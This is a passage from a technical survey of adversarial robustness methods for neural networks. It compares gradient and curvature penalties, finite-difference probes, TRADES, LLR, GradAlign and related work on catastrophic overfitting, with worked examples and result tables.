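These searches also work for matrices other than J. Cui and colleagues applied theirs to J − Jᵀ, whose norm is zero when J is symmetric, and trained a network with 1,024 inputs and outputs to have a nearly symmetric Jacobian. *Learning Cocoercive Conservative Denoisers via Helmholtz Decomposition for Poisson Inverse Problems* (2025) uses power iteration to measure the norm of J − Jᵀ in image-denoising networks. For classifiers, Tsyganov and colleagues, motivated by the theorem of Roth's group, penalised the (2,∞) norm of J, which is the length of its longest row.

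Two papers avoid iterating on the whole network. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) estimates spectral norms separately for each type of layer, for example by approximating the norm of a convolution by that of its kernel. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) builds a small set of directions from the linear function that the network computes around x, and penalises changes in the prediction along those directions. This replaces the inner loop of PGD, which needs several forward and backward passes for every update.

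A more basic objection is that the operator norm may be the wrong target. The equation-solving networks in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* already have some error e before any attack. If J now stands for the Jacobian of that error, a small step r raises the squared error by

2e·Jr + |Jr|².

For very short steps the first term dominates, and the best direction is Jᵀe, which takes a single backward pass. The operator norm maximises only the second term. In the paper's experiments, the damage from real attacks followed the size of Jᵀe more closely than the operator norm, especially when the attacks were small. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) also uses the error, training an image denoiser with one finite step along the denoiser's current error and setting the step length from a running estimate of the response.

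For the example matrix, suppose the error is e = (0, 0.1). A step of length h along the second input raises the squared error by 0.2h + h², and a step along the first raises it by 9h². The second input therefore raises the error more when h is below 0.025, and the first does when h is above it, so the worst direction depends on how large a step the attacker can take. Comparing with the clean output, as in virtual adversarial training and the theorem of Roth's group, sets e to zero and leaves only the term that the operator norm controls.

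## Probing at the full attack radius

An attacker who may change every pixel by up to 8/255 looks for the highest loss anywhere within that distance, and the slope at the original image only partly indicates where that is. Supporters of adversarial training therefore argue that a derivative at x is the wrong quantity to penalise, however precisely one computes it, and that a defence has to test the network as far out as the attacker can go.

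Suppose, for example, that the loss along a line from x is flat up to a distance of 0.01 and then rises with slope 10. A finite difference with h = 0.005 returns 0. With h = 0.03, just under 8/255, the loss has risen by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, so the difference quotient is 0.2/0.03, or about 6.7. More precise arithmetic would not reveal the rise at the shorter step, because 0 is already the correct derivative at x.

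### How much a small gradient guarantees

Finlay and Oberman worked out what else has to hold before a small gradient protects a network. They use a margin loss ℓ, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. It is negative when the network is right and reaches zero at the decision boundary, so the gap to an error is −ℓ(x). Let g be the gradient of this loss, and let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the true loss exceeds its linear prediction:

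ω(ε) = greatest value of ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − g·v, over all inputs x and all steps v of norm at most ε.

The linear part g·v is at most ε‖g‖*, by the definition of the dual norm. Hence

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖* + ω(ε).

An error needs ℓ(x + v) to reach zero, so no adversarial example lies closer than ε if

(gap − ω(ε)) / ‖g‖* ≥ ε.

A robust network therefore needs a small gradient, a small ω(ε) and a large gap. In the running example with a lead of 2, ω is zero because the logits are linear, and the bound gives the exact distance to the boundary, 0.63. For the loss that is flat and then steep, the gradient is zero but ω(0.03) is at least 0.2, so the bound can guarantee robustness at that distance only if the gap exceeds 0.2.

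Nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman sampled it and fitted an extreme-value distribution to the samples, which makes the resulting bound a heuristic, and it fails on some test images. Their estimates for CIFAR-10, with distances in Euclidean length, are still informative:

| Training | Mean gradient | Largest gradient | ω(0.5) | ω(1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.05 | 122.34 | 1.80 | 3.13 |
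| PGD, radius 8/255 | 0.40 | 2.52 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.58 | 4.43 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 0.35 | 1.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The penalty used finite differences with h = 0.01, yet at λ = 1 it reduced ω by a factor of about 60 at a distance 100 times as long. These networks therefore did not become flat at the data and steep beyond it, as the objection predicts. This may be partly because a finite difference includes some of the non-linear error, so penalising it also limits ω(h). But that argument only covers a distance of 0.01, and the method does not guarantee a reduction at longer distances. The stronger penalty also raised the clean error from 4.36% to 20.31%.

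### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises because gradients fail to lead the attack to nearby adversarial examples. Training can shrink the gradient and the gap together, but the bound also allows training to flatten the loss at x while ω accounts for the entire rise in loss.

Defensive distillation can fail in both ways, depending on the temperature, the number that divides the logits before softmax. Finlay and Oberman measure the margin here as the difference between probabilities. In the running example, a temperature of 50 cuts the gradient of this margin from 0.66 to 0.032, but it also pushes both probabilities towards one half, which cuts the margin itself by a larger factor, from 0.76 to 0.02. If the logits instead end up 50 times as large, the margin at x is close to 1, but it has to rise from 0 to that value within the same distance of 0.63, so its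 slope at the boundary grows from 1.6 to 79. The gradient at x then vanishes, and all the sensitivity is in ω.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made this a general concern in 2018 with *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They showed that several published defences seemed strong because their gradients were hidden or very small, and that attacks designed to get around this could still find adversarial examples. According to Finlay and Oberman, researchers have since been sceptical of any defence based on small gradients and expect it to be tested with attacks that do not follow the local gradient. Finlay and Oberman tested their own defence with PGD, a gradient-free attack and two others that can evade masking. PGD found the closest adversarial image in most cases, but one of the other three attacks did better for a significant share of images.

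### Penalising the whole difference

A penalty can also measure the change in output over the full radius. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds to the ordinary loss

β × greatest value of D(p(x), p(x + r)), over steps r of norm at most ε.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes TRADES as a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions for the clean and adversarial inputs. Virtual adversarial training uses the same divergence but finds its direction from a second-order expansion at x, whereas TRADES searches for r with several attack steps.

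TRADES is a difference penalty whose step h equals the attack radius ε. It doesn't divide by the step length, but when the radius is fixed, leaving out the division only rescales β. For very small ε, the penalty would reduce to ½rᵀ(JᵀFJ)r, a measure of the Jacobian. At ε = 8/255, it also includes the effect of the network's nonlinearity between x and the edge of the allowed region.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, likewise describes a penalty on |f(x + r) − f(x)|², where r comes from a one-step attack, as a finite-difference estimate of a directional derivative. Pan also found that the difference has to start from the clean image. When it started from the random point where the attack begins, the penalty flattened the gradient that the attack uses, and the network lost its robustness.

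A long step can also miss increases in the loss between its endpoints. Suppose the loss rises from x with slope 10 up to a distance of 0.015 and then falls back to its original level at 0.03. A single step of 0.03 measures no change, although an attacker who stops halfway raises the loss by 0.15. The derivative at x would reveal this increase. TRADES and PGD training reduce the risk of missing such increases by searching inside the region in several steps, which one-step adversarial training does not do.

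### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD makes adversarial training slow, so many researchers have tried training on FGSM examples instead. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter described a sudden failure of this method, which they called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measured it on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at x and at a random point within the radius, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

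FGSM finds the exact worst step if the loss gradient is constant throughout the allowed region. Training on its examples lowers the loss only at the points that FGSM reaches. If the gradient varies, the loss can be low at those points but high between them and x, as in the example where the loss rises and falls back. FGSM then produces harmless images, and training on them does not reduce the high loss closer to x.

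Teymourian and colleagues observed this pattern directly when they varied the length of the FGSM step on a collapsed network. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early sign of the same distortion. In that thesis, a few training examples already have a lower loss after an attack meant to raise it, even before the collapse.

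Wong's group recommended starting FGSM from a random point and suggested that this works by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue instead that it helps by shortening the average step. When they forced PGD examples onto the corners of the allowed region, where plain FGSM also places them, training still gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Even with the random start, training worked only up to a radius of 9/255 and ended at 0% for 10/255.

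Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One of the filters had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

More attack steps usually prevent the collapse. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy was 0% with one or two steps and about 46% with four or more. But the number of steps needed depends on the set-up, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained successfully at the same radius with two steps of half the radius each.

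### Penalties on curvature and non-linearity

If a derivative at x misleads only when the loss is far from linear, one can keep the derivative and penalise the non-linearity. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, gave a theoretical reason for doing so. Let H be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, ν its largest eigenvalue and c the gap to an error. For a two-class network with a quadratic loss, the distance to the nearest error is at least

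(|g|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/|g|²) − 1).

With the running example's values, |g| = √10 and c = 2, this bound tends to 0.63 as the curvature ν vanishes and falls to 0.39 at ν = 10. If the gradient then shrank to zero with ν still at 10, the bound would rise only to √(2c/ν) ≈ 0.63.

Their method, CURE, penalises the change in the gradient over a finite step:

|g(x + hz) − g(x)|², where z = sign(g)/|sign(g)|.

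For a short step hz on a smooth loss, the squared change in the gradient is about h²|Hz|², where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. Random directions z would estimate the Frobenius norm of H, by Hutchinson's identity. But only a few eigenvalues of H are large, and the gradient is a more useful choice of z because it points largely towards the leading eigenvector. The average cosine between the gradient and that eigenvector was 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. The step has to be finite because the second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero except where a unit switches on or off, and a finite step can cross those points.

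Twenty epochs of fine-tuning with CURE raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under 20 steps of PGD from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. On a wide residual network, CURE reached 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the wide network for gradient masking. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered the accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving it at 44.5%, so the network's robustness does not seem to come from masking.

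Local linearity regularisation, or LLR, searches for the place where the linear prediction is worst. Qin and colleagues define

γ(ε, x) = greatest value of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·g|, over steps δ of size at most ε,

where ℓ is now the cross-entropy loss. This resembles ω, but it belongs to one input and counts errors in both directions. The change in loss can never exceed |δ·g| + γ, so they penalise both parts:

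λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ·g|, with δ the step that attains γ.

The table applies the different measures to the two losses along a line:

| Loss along the line | Slope at x | Difference quotient, h = 0.03 | γ for steps up to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat to 0.01, then slope 10 | 0 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| Rises to 0.015, back to start at 0.03 | 10 | 0 | 0.3 |

Only γ is large in both cases. For cross-entropy, a small γ even limits the gradient. If a local quadratic model is accurate, |δ·g| is at most √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the correct class. A confident network has p close to 1, so with γ = 0.02 its first-order change δ·g has magnitude at most about 0.2.

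LLR uses an attack-like search to find δ, but it needs only two steps, while adversarial training needs more. With two steps and μ = 0, LLR reached 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, while two-step adversarial training fell to 0%. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy after 7 hours of training, compared with 39.7% after 36 hours for adversarial training with 30 steps. This advantage disappeared at 16/255, where both methods had about 6% robust accuracy and LLR had much lower clean accuracy.

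The comparison on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. These networks have smooth activations, and all the figures are robust accuracies at 8/255:

| Training | 20-step FGSM | Untargeted attack | Attack on every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

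Adversarial training performs best under the two weaker attacks but falls behind TRADES and LLR under the strongest. Qin and colleagues suspect that some masking occurs even in standard adversarial training.

GradAlign, the method of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, keeps FGSM training and adds

1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η)), with η drawn at random from the allowed region.

GradAlign constrains only the direction of the gradient. In the running example, g always points along (−3, 1, 0), so the penalty is zero no matter how sensitive the network is. GradAlign therefore cannot replace adversarial training, but it keeps the one-step attack accurate. It prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at every radius tested, up to 32/255, and brought FGSM training close to ten-step PGD. Because of double backpropagation, training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

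Later methods aim to avoid that slowdown. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, report that aligning the logits instead of the gradients halves the training time and gives better results. Aligning the logits is close to a Jacobian penalty with random probes. They then drop the alignment altogether and keep only the noise on the images.

ELLE, by Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, needs only values of the loss. It draws two random points a and b from the allowed region and a random weight α, and penalises

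(ℓ((1 − α)a + αb) − (1 − α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b))².

The penalty is zero for every choice of points if the loss is linear. For the example loss that rises and falls back, the end points 0 and 0.03 with α = ½ give a penalty of 0.15² = 0.0225. Ordinary backpropagation can differentiate the penalty. The method was designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting with less computation than GradAlign.

Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, penalise the Hessian itself. For each wrong class j, let m be the correct logit minus logit j. Their penalty is

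λ₁ × sum over j of (‖∇m‖ + λ₂‖H_m‖),

where ‖∇m‖ is the dual norm of the gradient and ‖H_m‖ is an operator norm of the Hessian of m. Ten steps of gradient ascent, using only Hessian-vector products, find the direction of greatest curvature. They prove a lower bound on the distance to an error that uses the greatest curvature within the radius, so it does not need the loss to be quadratic. It does assume twice-differentiable logits, which excludes ReLU. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the curvature term improved on the gradient term alone, though on MNIST only against the larger attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training was still better at small and moderate radii. The authors call these results preliminary.

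### Recent work on the collapse

Local linearity only partly explains catastrophic overfitting. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concludes from a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a planted trigger, and identifies the training perturbation as the trigger.

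To find out why training does not recover, Pan saved a running average of the weights alongside the current ones and moved in a straight line from the average to the collapsed network. Along this path, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD lost 69 to 77% of its value. The loss therefore gives gradient descent almost no push back toward the average. As a remedy, Pan resets the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying method, which includes the penalty on clean and adversarial logits, collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it. Pan notes that the four runs with the reset are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

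Teymourian and colleagues change the length of the probe instead. Their method, SORA, compares the slope along the FGSM direction at the start and at the end of the step. If s is the second slope divided by the first, the next step has length

0.02/(1 − s), up to a maximum of twice the attack radius.

A linear loss has s = 1 and gets the maximum step. The loss that rises and falls back has s = −1 and gets a step of 0.01, which lands on the rising side. The adjustment adds almost no computation because training has already computed both gradients. A running average of s from earlier batches sets the step for the next batch. SORA also draws a random step length for each pixel. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images on which one-step methods often fail, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, compared with 1.9% for FGSM training with strong noise.

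The ablation by Teymourian and colleagues suggests that the length of the perturbations matters more than their variety, although the paper stresses variety. Removing the random step lengths barely changed accuracy under PGD, from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive length reduced it to 17.23%. This agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's earlier conclusion about random starts.

A shared benchmark, from which Pan takes all the figures but those for the new method, shows how the linearity penalties compare under AutoAttack at 8/255. The figures are means and standard deviations over several runs:

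| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% |
| FGSM with ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% |
| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 27.15 ± 0.04% |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero because the benchmark keeps the best checkpoint, which usually predates the collapse. GradAlign is stable and beats plain PGD training, but not PGD with averaged weights. The huge spread for ELLE on CIFAR-10 suggests that at least one run lost nearly all its robustness, so random checks of linearity do not always prevent the collapse.

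## Random or worst-case directions: theory and results

Random probes and attack-like searches both lead to a penalty on how fast the outputs change, but they weight input directions differently. Supporters of random probes, such as the groups of Varga and Hoffman, rely on an unbiased estimate of average sensitivity that takes little compute. This average includes the worst direction along with all the others. Critics answer that an attacker needs only the few most sensitive directions, which an average over thousands can hide.

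### How rarely a random direction is the worst one

Let v be a random unit vector in a space of n inputs. Its squared entries average 1/n each, so Hutchinson's identity becomes

E|Jv|² = ‖J‖²/n,

where ‖J‖ is again the Frobenius norm. The gap between average and worst is widest when J has rank one, so that J = σabᵀ for two unit vectors a and b. Only the component of a step along b then has any effect, and the response is |Jv| = σ|b·v|. The worst direction gives σ, while the root-mean-square response to a random direction is σ/√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a random step therefore typically moves the logits about 1/388 as far as the worst step of the same length.

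Drawing more vectors hardly helps. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* bounds the probability that a random unit vector's inner product with a fixed unit vector has magnitude t or more. The bound is 2exp(−cnt²), where c is a constant. For the image above, the inner product is approximately normal, with standard deviation 1/388. Its magnitude exceeds 0.01 about once in 10,000 draws and 0.02 less than once in 100 trillion.

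That paper measures a trained network's robustness by searching for the largest eigenvalue of JᵀFJ, the same matrix as in virtual adversarial training. It tries many random directions and keeps the greatest response. This would fail in the space of images, so the paper searches with a smaller matrix. The rank of JᵀFJ is at most the number of classes K, and a K × K matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues. Even this smaller search is slow. With ten classes and one non-zero eigenvalue, a random direction reaches half of that eigenvalue in about 1.5% of draws, so a 95% chance of success takes about 200 draws. Power iteration would find the eigenvector in one step in this case. Building the smaller matrix also requires one gradient per class.

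The paper also bounds the eigenvalue by the squared spectral norm of J times the largest value of pₖ(1 − pₖ). This bound fails in the running example with a lead of 2, where the eigenvalue is 1.05 but the bound is 0.94. The bound is correct if it is doubled.

### What the average retains

These probabilities matter when searching for the worst direction, but much less when taking an average. A penalty multiplies the squared response by n, or absorbs that factor into λ. For the rank-one Jacobian, n|Jv|² averages exactly σ², and its standard deviation is at most about 1.41σ² for any n. Every random vector has a small component along b, and multiplying by n compensates for its size. The factor of 388 therefore shows that a random step is a poor attack, but not that a random penalty misses the direction an attacker would use.

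The two norms also cannot drift arbitrarily far apart. For a matrix of rank r,

spectral norm ≤ Frobenius norm ≤ √r × spectral norm.

The rank of J cannot exceed the number of classes, so its Frobenius norm is at most 3.2 times its spectral norm with ten classes and 32 times with 1,000. This inequality by itself is not a reason to prefer penalising either norm. Jakubovitz and Giryes cite it to justify penalising the Frobenius norm, while Cui and colleagues use it to argue for the spectral norm, because driving the spectral norm to zero also drives the Frobenius norm to zero.

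A Frobenius norm penalty shrinks all the singular values of the Jacobian, not only the largest, so it can remove sensitivity that the network needs. Suppose a network with ten logits performs best when its Jacobian has ten singular values of 1. A limit of 1 on the spectral norm allows this. A limit of 1 on the Frobenius norm requires the squares of the values to sum to at most 1, so ten equal values can be at most 0.32 each. Raising the Frobenius limit to √10 allows ten values of 1 again, but it also allows a single value of 3.16, which would make the network much more vulnerable to attack.

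Measurements suggest that the Jacobians of real networks are far from rank one. Tsyganov and colleagues report the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, for a wide residual network without a Jacobian penalty. It was 32.0 on CIFAR-100 and 30.9 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The Frobenius norm was therefore between five and six times the spectral norm, and the leading direction accounted for only about 3% of the squared Frobenius norm.

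Roth and colleagues predicted on similar grounds that Frobenius penalties would protect less well than spectral ones against iterative attacks of limited Euclidean length. They argue that the leading singular vector determines the best attack on the linearised network, and that the Frobenius norm only gives an upper bound on its effect. They describe the Frobenius norm as the sum of the singular values, which is a different norm, but the argument works for both. They based the prediction on theory rather than on an experiment comparing the two penalties.

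### Virtual adversarial training without the search

The most careful test of the two kinds of direction comes from Miyato and colleagues, who compared virtual adversarial training with a version that skips the power iteration. They call this version random perturbation training. It penalises the same divergence between predictions, at a random point at distance ε from the input. To second order, the two penalties are

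random: ½ε² × (sum of the eigenvalues of JᵀFJ)/n

adversarial: ½ε² × (largest eigenvalue of JᵀFJ).

The comparison is thus between an average and a maximum for the same matrix. The table gives test errors. The SVHN result and the CIFAR-10 result with 4,000 labels come from a smaller network than their best figures do.

| Task | No penalty | Random perturbation | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
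| MNIST, all labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 100 labels | not given | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| MNIST, 1,000 labels | not given | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | not given | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | not given | 18.56% | 14.87% |

With all the labels, random perturbations achieved 57% of the adversarial method's improvement on MNIST and 43% on CIFAR-10. The gap was largest with 100 labelled digits, where the random method's error also varied far more between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.30 points compared with 0.03 for the adversarial method.

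Two effects could explain the gap. Random directions make the training gradient noisier, and they put most of the smoothing into directions where the network is already smooth. Miyato and colleagues tried to separate these effects on MNIST, where the random method's gradient noise, relative to the gradient's mean, reached three times that of the adversarial method. They averaged nine random perturbations per update, which reduced the noise at the start of training to the adversarial level, and tuned the penalty's weight α to 7. Although the random method now took more than three times as many passes through the network, the adversarial method still did better with one perturbation and α = 1, so noise alone does not explain the gap.

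Miyato and colleagues report α = 7 as the best value for the random penalty, so a stronger penalty presumably did not help. Even with α = 7, the random penalty on a given network is at least 12 times smaller than the worst-case penalty to second order, because MNIST images have 784 pixels and JᵀFJ has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues with ten classes. The second-order formula is only a rough guide at their step length of 2.0.

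This makes a good case for using worst-case directions to improve accuracy. On robustness, the control shows only that the adversarially trained network was better at resisting virtual adversarial perturbations, the kind it trained on.

### The two penalties under PGD

Cui and colleagues tested random probes against PGD alongside their two spectral methods. They raised the strength of every penalty on the same schedule, from 25% to 95% over four stages of training, using settings meant not to favour any method. Random probes were unstable at that strength, so Cui and colleagues added a second run at a tenth of it. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

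| Penalty | Jacobian, CIFAR-10 | Jacobian, CIFAR-100 | Hessian, CIFAR-10 | Hessian, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full strength | 60.1% / 30.1% | 1.0% / 1.0% | 38.5% / 30.0% | 13.4% / 8.2% |
| Random, one tenth | 92.5% / 14.2% | 69.9% / 5.9% | 84.8% / 19.5% | 61.9% / 10.1% |
| Power iteration | 75.9% / 45.6% | 37.4% / 20.2% | 70.2% / 34.8% | 43.1% / 17.3% |

With the penalty at full strength, random probes do worse than power iteration on both measures in every column, and on CIFAR-100 the Jacobian penalty reduced the network's accuracy to chance. At a tenth of that strength, the network keeps nearly all its clean accuracy but gains much less robustness.

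The shared schedule puts the random method at a disadvantage. The squared Frobenius norm can be up to ten times the squared spectral norm on CIFAR-10 and up to 100 times on CIFAR-100, so the same weight can produce a much stronger penalty with the random method. In Cui and colleagues' formulas, only the random penalty is squared, which widens the gap further while the norms are above 1. The random method's two strengths are a factor of ten apart, which leaves most of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy unexplored. Linear interpolation between the two random settings for the CIFAR-10 Jacobian gives a robust accuracy of about 22% at power iteration's clean accuracy of 75.9%. A well-tuned random penalty might do better, but it would have to double that figure to match power iteration's robust accuracy.

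Cui and colleagues blame the variance of the estimator, but their experiment cannot confirm this because it includes neither several probes per image nor the exact Frobenius norm. Hoffman's group had found that one probe worked as well as the exact norm on MNIST, which suggests that the regularisation strength or the choice of norm matters more than variance, at least on easy problems. The methods also used unequal amounts of computation, since training took 2.2 times as long with the spectral methods as with random probes on the CIFAR-10 Hessian. The random method could have used the extra time for more probes.

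The spectral and Frobenius penalties of Johansson and colleagues differed much less, perhaps partly because their single power iteration starts from a random input direction, which puts it between a random probe and a full search. In the running example, the squared response to a random unit vector in logit space averages 5 and has a maximum of 9. After one round trip from a random input direction, the average is 7.

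### Looking for the most sensitive input

Tsyganov and colleagues use random probes to find a worst case. They penalise the two-to-infinity norm, which is the length of a matrix's longest row. Their Jacobian has a row for each input entry and a column for each logit, so in the running example, where J has one row per logit, the norm is the length of the longest column. It equals the (1,2) operator norm and measures how far the logits move when one colour value of one pixel changes.

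Their estimator, TwINEst, works as follows in that layout:

1. Draw a vector s of random signs, with one entry per input.
2. Compute JᵀJs, using a JVP and then a VJP.
3. Multiply the result by s, entry by entry, and average over m draws.
4. Choose the input with the largest average and compute its column exactly, with one more JVP.

The average in step 3 estimates the squared length of every column at once, because the products of different signs cancel as they do in Hutchinson's identity. For the example matrix, a single draw gives exactly (9, 1, 0) because the columns are perpendicular, and step 4 then returns the correct norm, 3.

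They avoid power iteration because it can get stuck on this norm, since each round keeps only the output with the largest response. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, 29.5% of random starts point far enough towards the second input that the search settles there and returns 1 instead of 2.

TwINEst can also choose the wrong column when it uses too few draws. Let Δ be the gap between the largest squared column length and the next one down, and let R be the length of the longest row of JᵀJ once its diagonal is set to zero. The method finds the right column with probability 1 − δ if

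m > 8 log(2n/δ) × (R/Δ)².

For CIFAR images and a 5% risk of failure, the factor in front of (R/Δ)² is about 94. Tsyganov and colleagues use four draws in training, so the penalty may often fall on an input that looks sensitive rather than on the most sensitive one.

A wide residual network was trained with each of four penalties. The attacks change each pixel by at most 2/255, and PGD takes two steps. The figures are averages over three runs.

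| Penalty | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, FGSM | CIFAR-100, PGD | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, FGSM | TinyImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 24.4% | 11.7% | 57.8% | 30.4% | 20.2% |
| Frobenius | 75.7% | 23.5% | 13.3% | 58.6% | 31.1% | 20.7% |
| Spectral | 75.7% | 23.3% | 11.3% | 57.4% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Infinity | 75.8% | 23.7% | 11.1% | 57.1% | 29.6% | 19.7% |
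| Two-to-infinity | 77.3% | 26.9% | 14.5% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 23.4% |

The Frobenius penalty gives higher accuracy under PGD than the spectral penalty on both datasets, contrary to what Roth's group predicted, though the difference on TinyImageNet is within the variation between runs. However, the spectral penalty seems to have had very little effect, and it may have been too weak. On CIFAR-100, the stable rank was 32.0 with or without it, and PGD accuracy was slightly lower with it. The appendix on training settings gives the learning rate and batch size but no penalty strengths, so readers cannot check whether the comparison was fair.

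The two-to-infinity penalty does best in five of the six columns and cuts the stable rank on CIFAR-100 from 32.0 to 18.3. It also uses the most computation. Tsyganov and colleagues count one Jacobian product for the Frobenius estimate, three in sequence for each of the spectral and infinity estimates, and five for TwINEst, the two-to-infinity estimate, with four of the five run in parallel. Applying the two-to-infinity penalty only once every 50 updates still raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by up to one point with a negligible slowdown, so the gain in clean accuracy does not depend on heavy computation.

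The gain in robustness is harder to interpret. The theorem of Roth's group, which motivated the penalty, would pair the longest column with an attacker whose total change is limited but who can put all of it into one colour value. The attacks in the table instead limit the change to each colour value separately, and they change nearly all of them. Although these attacks are mild, two steps of PGD reduce the best CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 77.3% to 14.5%, and a longer attack would probably lower it further. The penalties are more useful for improving generalisation than for defending against attacks.

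### Noise in language-model fine-tuning

The choice between random and adversarial directions also arises in fine-tuning pre-trained language models. Text consists of discrete tokens, so these methods perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. SMART (Jiang et al., 2019) uses gradient steps to find a small change to the embeddings that alters the model's prediction as much as possible, and penalises the resulting divergence. R3F (Aghajanyan et al., 2020) also penalises divergence but draws the change at random from a normal or uniform distribution. For small changes, SMART therefore penalises the greatest sensitivity and R3F the average, as in the comparison by Miyato and colleagues.

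By contrast, Aghajanyan and colleagues reported that R3F matched or beat earlier methods of this kind, including SMART, while running much faster. SMART also has a second term that keeps each update close to the previous model, so the search for a worst-case direction is not the only difference between the two methods. The benchmarks measured performance on ordinary text, where a random direction may be enough even if it would be a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

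## Finite differences or exact derivatives: accuracy and cost

Automatic differentiation computes the slope along a chosen probe direction exactly, while a finite difference approximates it. The finite difference avoids second derivatives, but its error depends on the step length h.

### The best step length

Let φ(h) be the loss at x + hd, where d is a unit direction. By Taylor's theorem, the forward difference is

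(φ(h) − φ(0)) / h = φ′(0) + (h/2)φ″(t), for some t between 0 and h.

If the curvature |φ″| never exceeds M along the step, the truncation error is at most hM/2. Rounding adds a second error. A computer stores each loss with a relative error of up to u, which is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁻⁸ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in the training of large models. Two losses of size ℓ can therefore shift the numerator by 2uℓ, and the total error is at most

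hM/2 + 2uℓ/h.

The sum is smallest where the two terms are equal, at h = 2√(uℓ/M), and its value there is 2√(uℓM).

A central difference, (φ(h) − φ(−h))/2h, has an error of at most h²M₃/6 + uℓ/h, where M₃ bounds the third derivative. With the loss and these derivatives all equal to 1, the best steps are:

| Method | Best step, 32-bit | Error bound | Best step, bfloat16 | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
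| Forward difference | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
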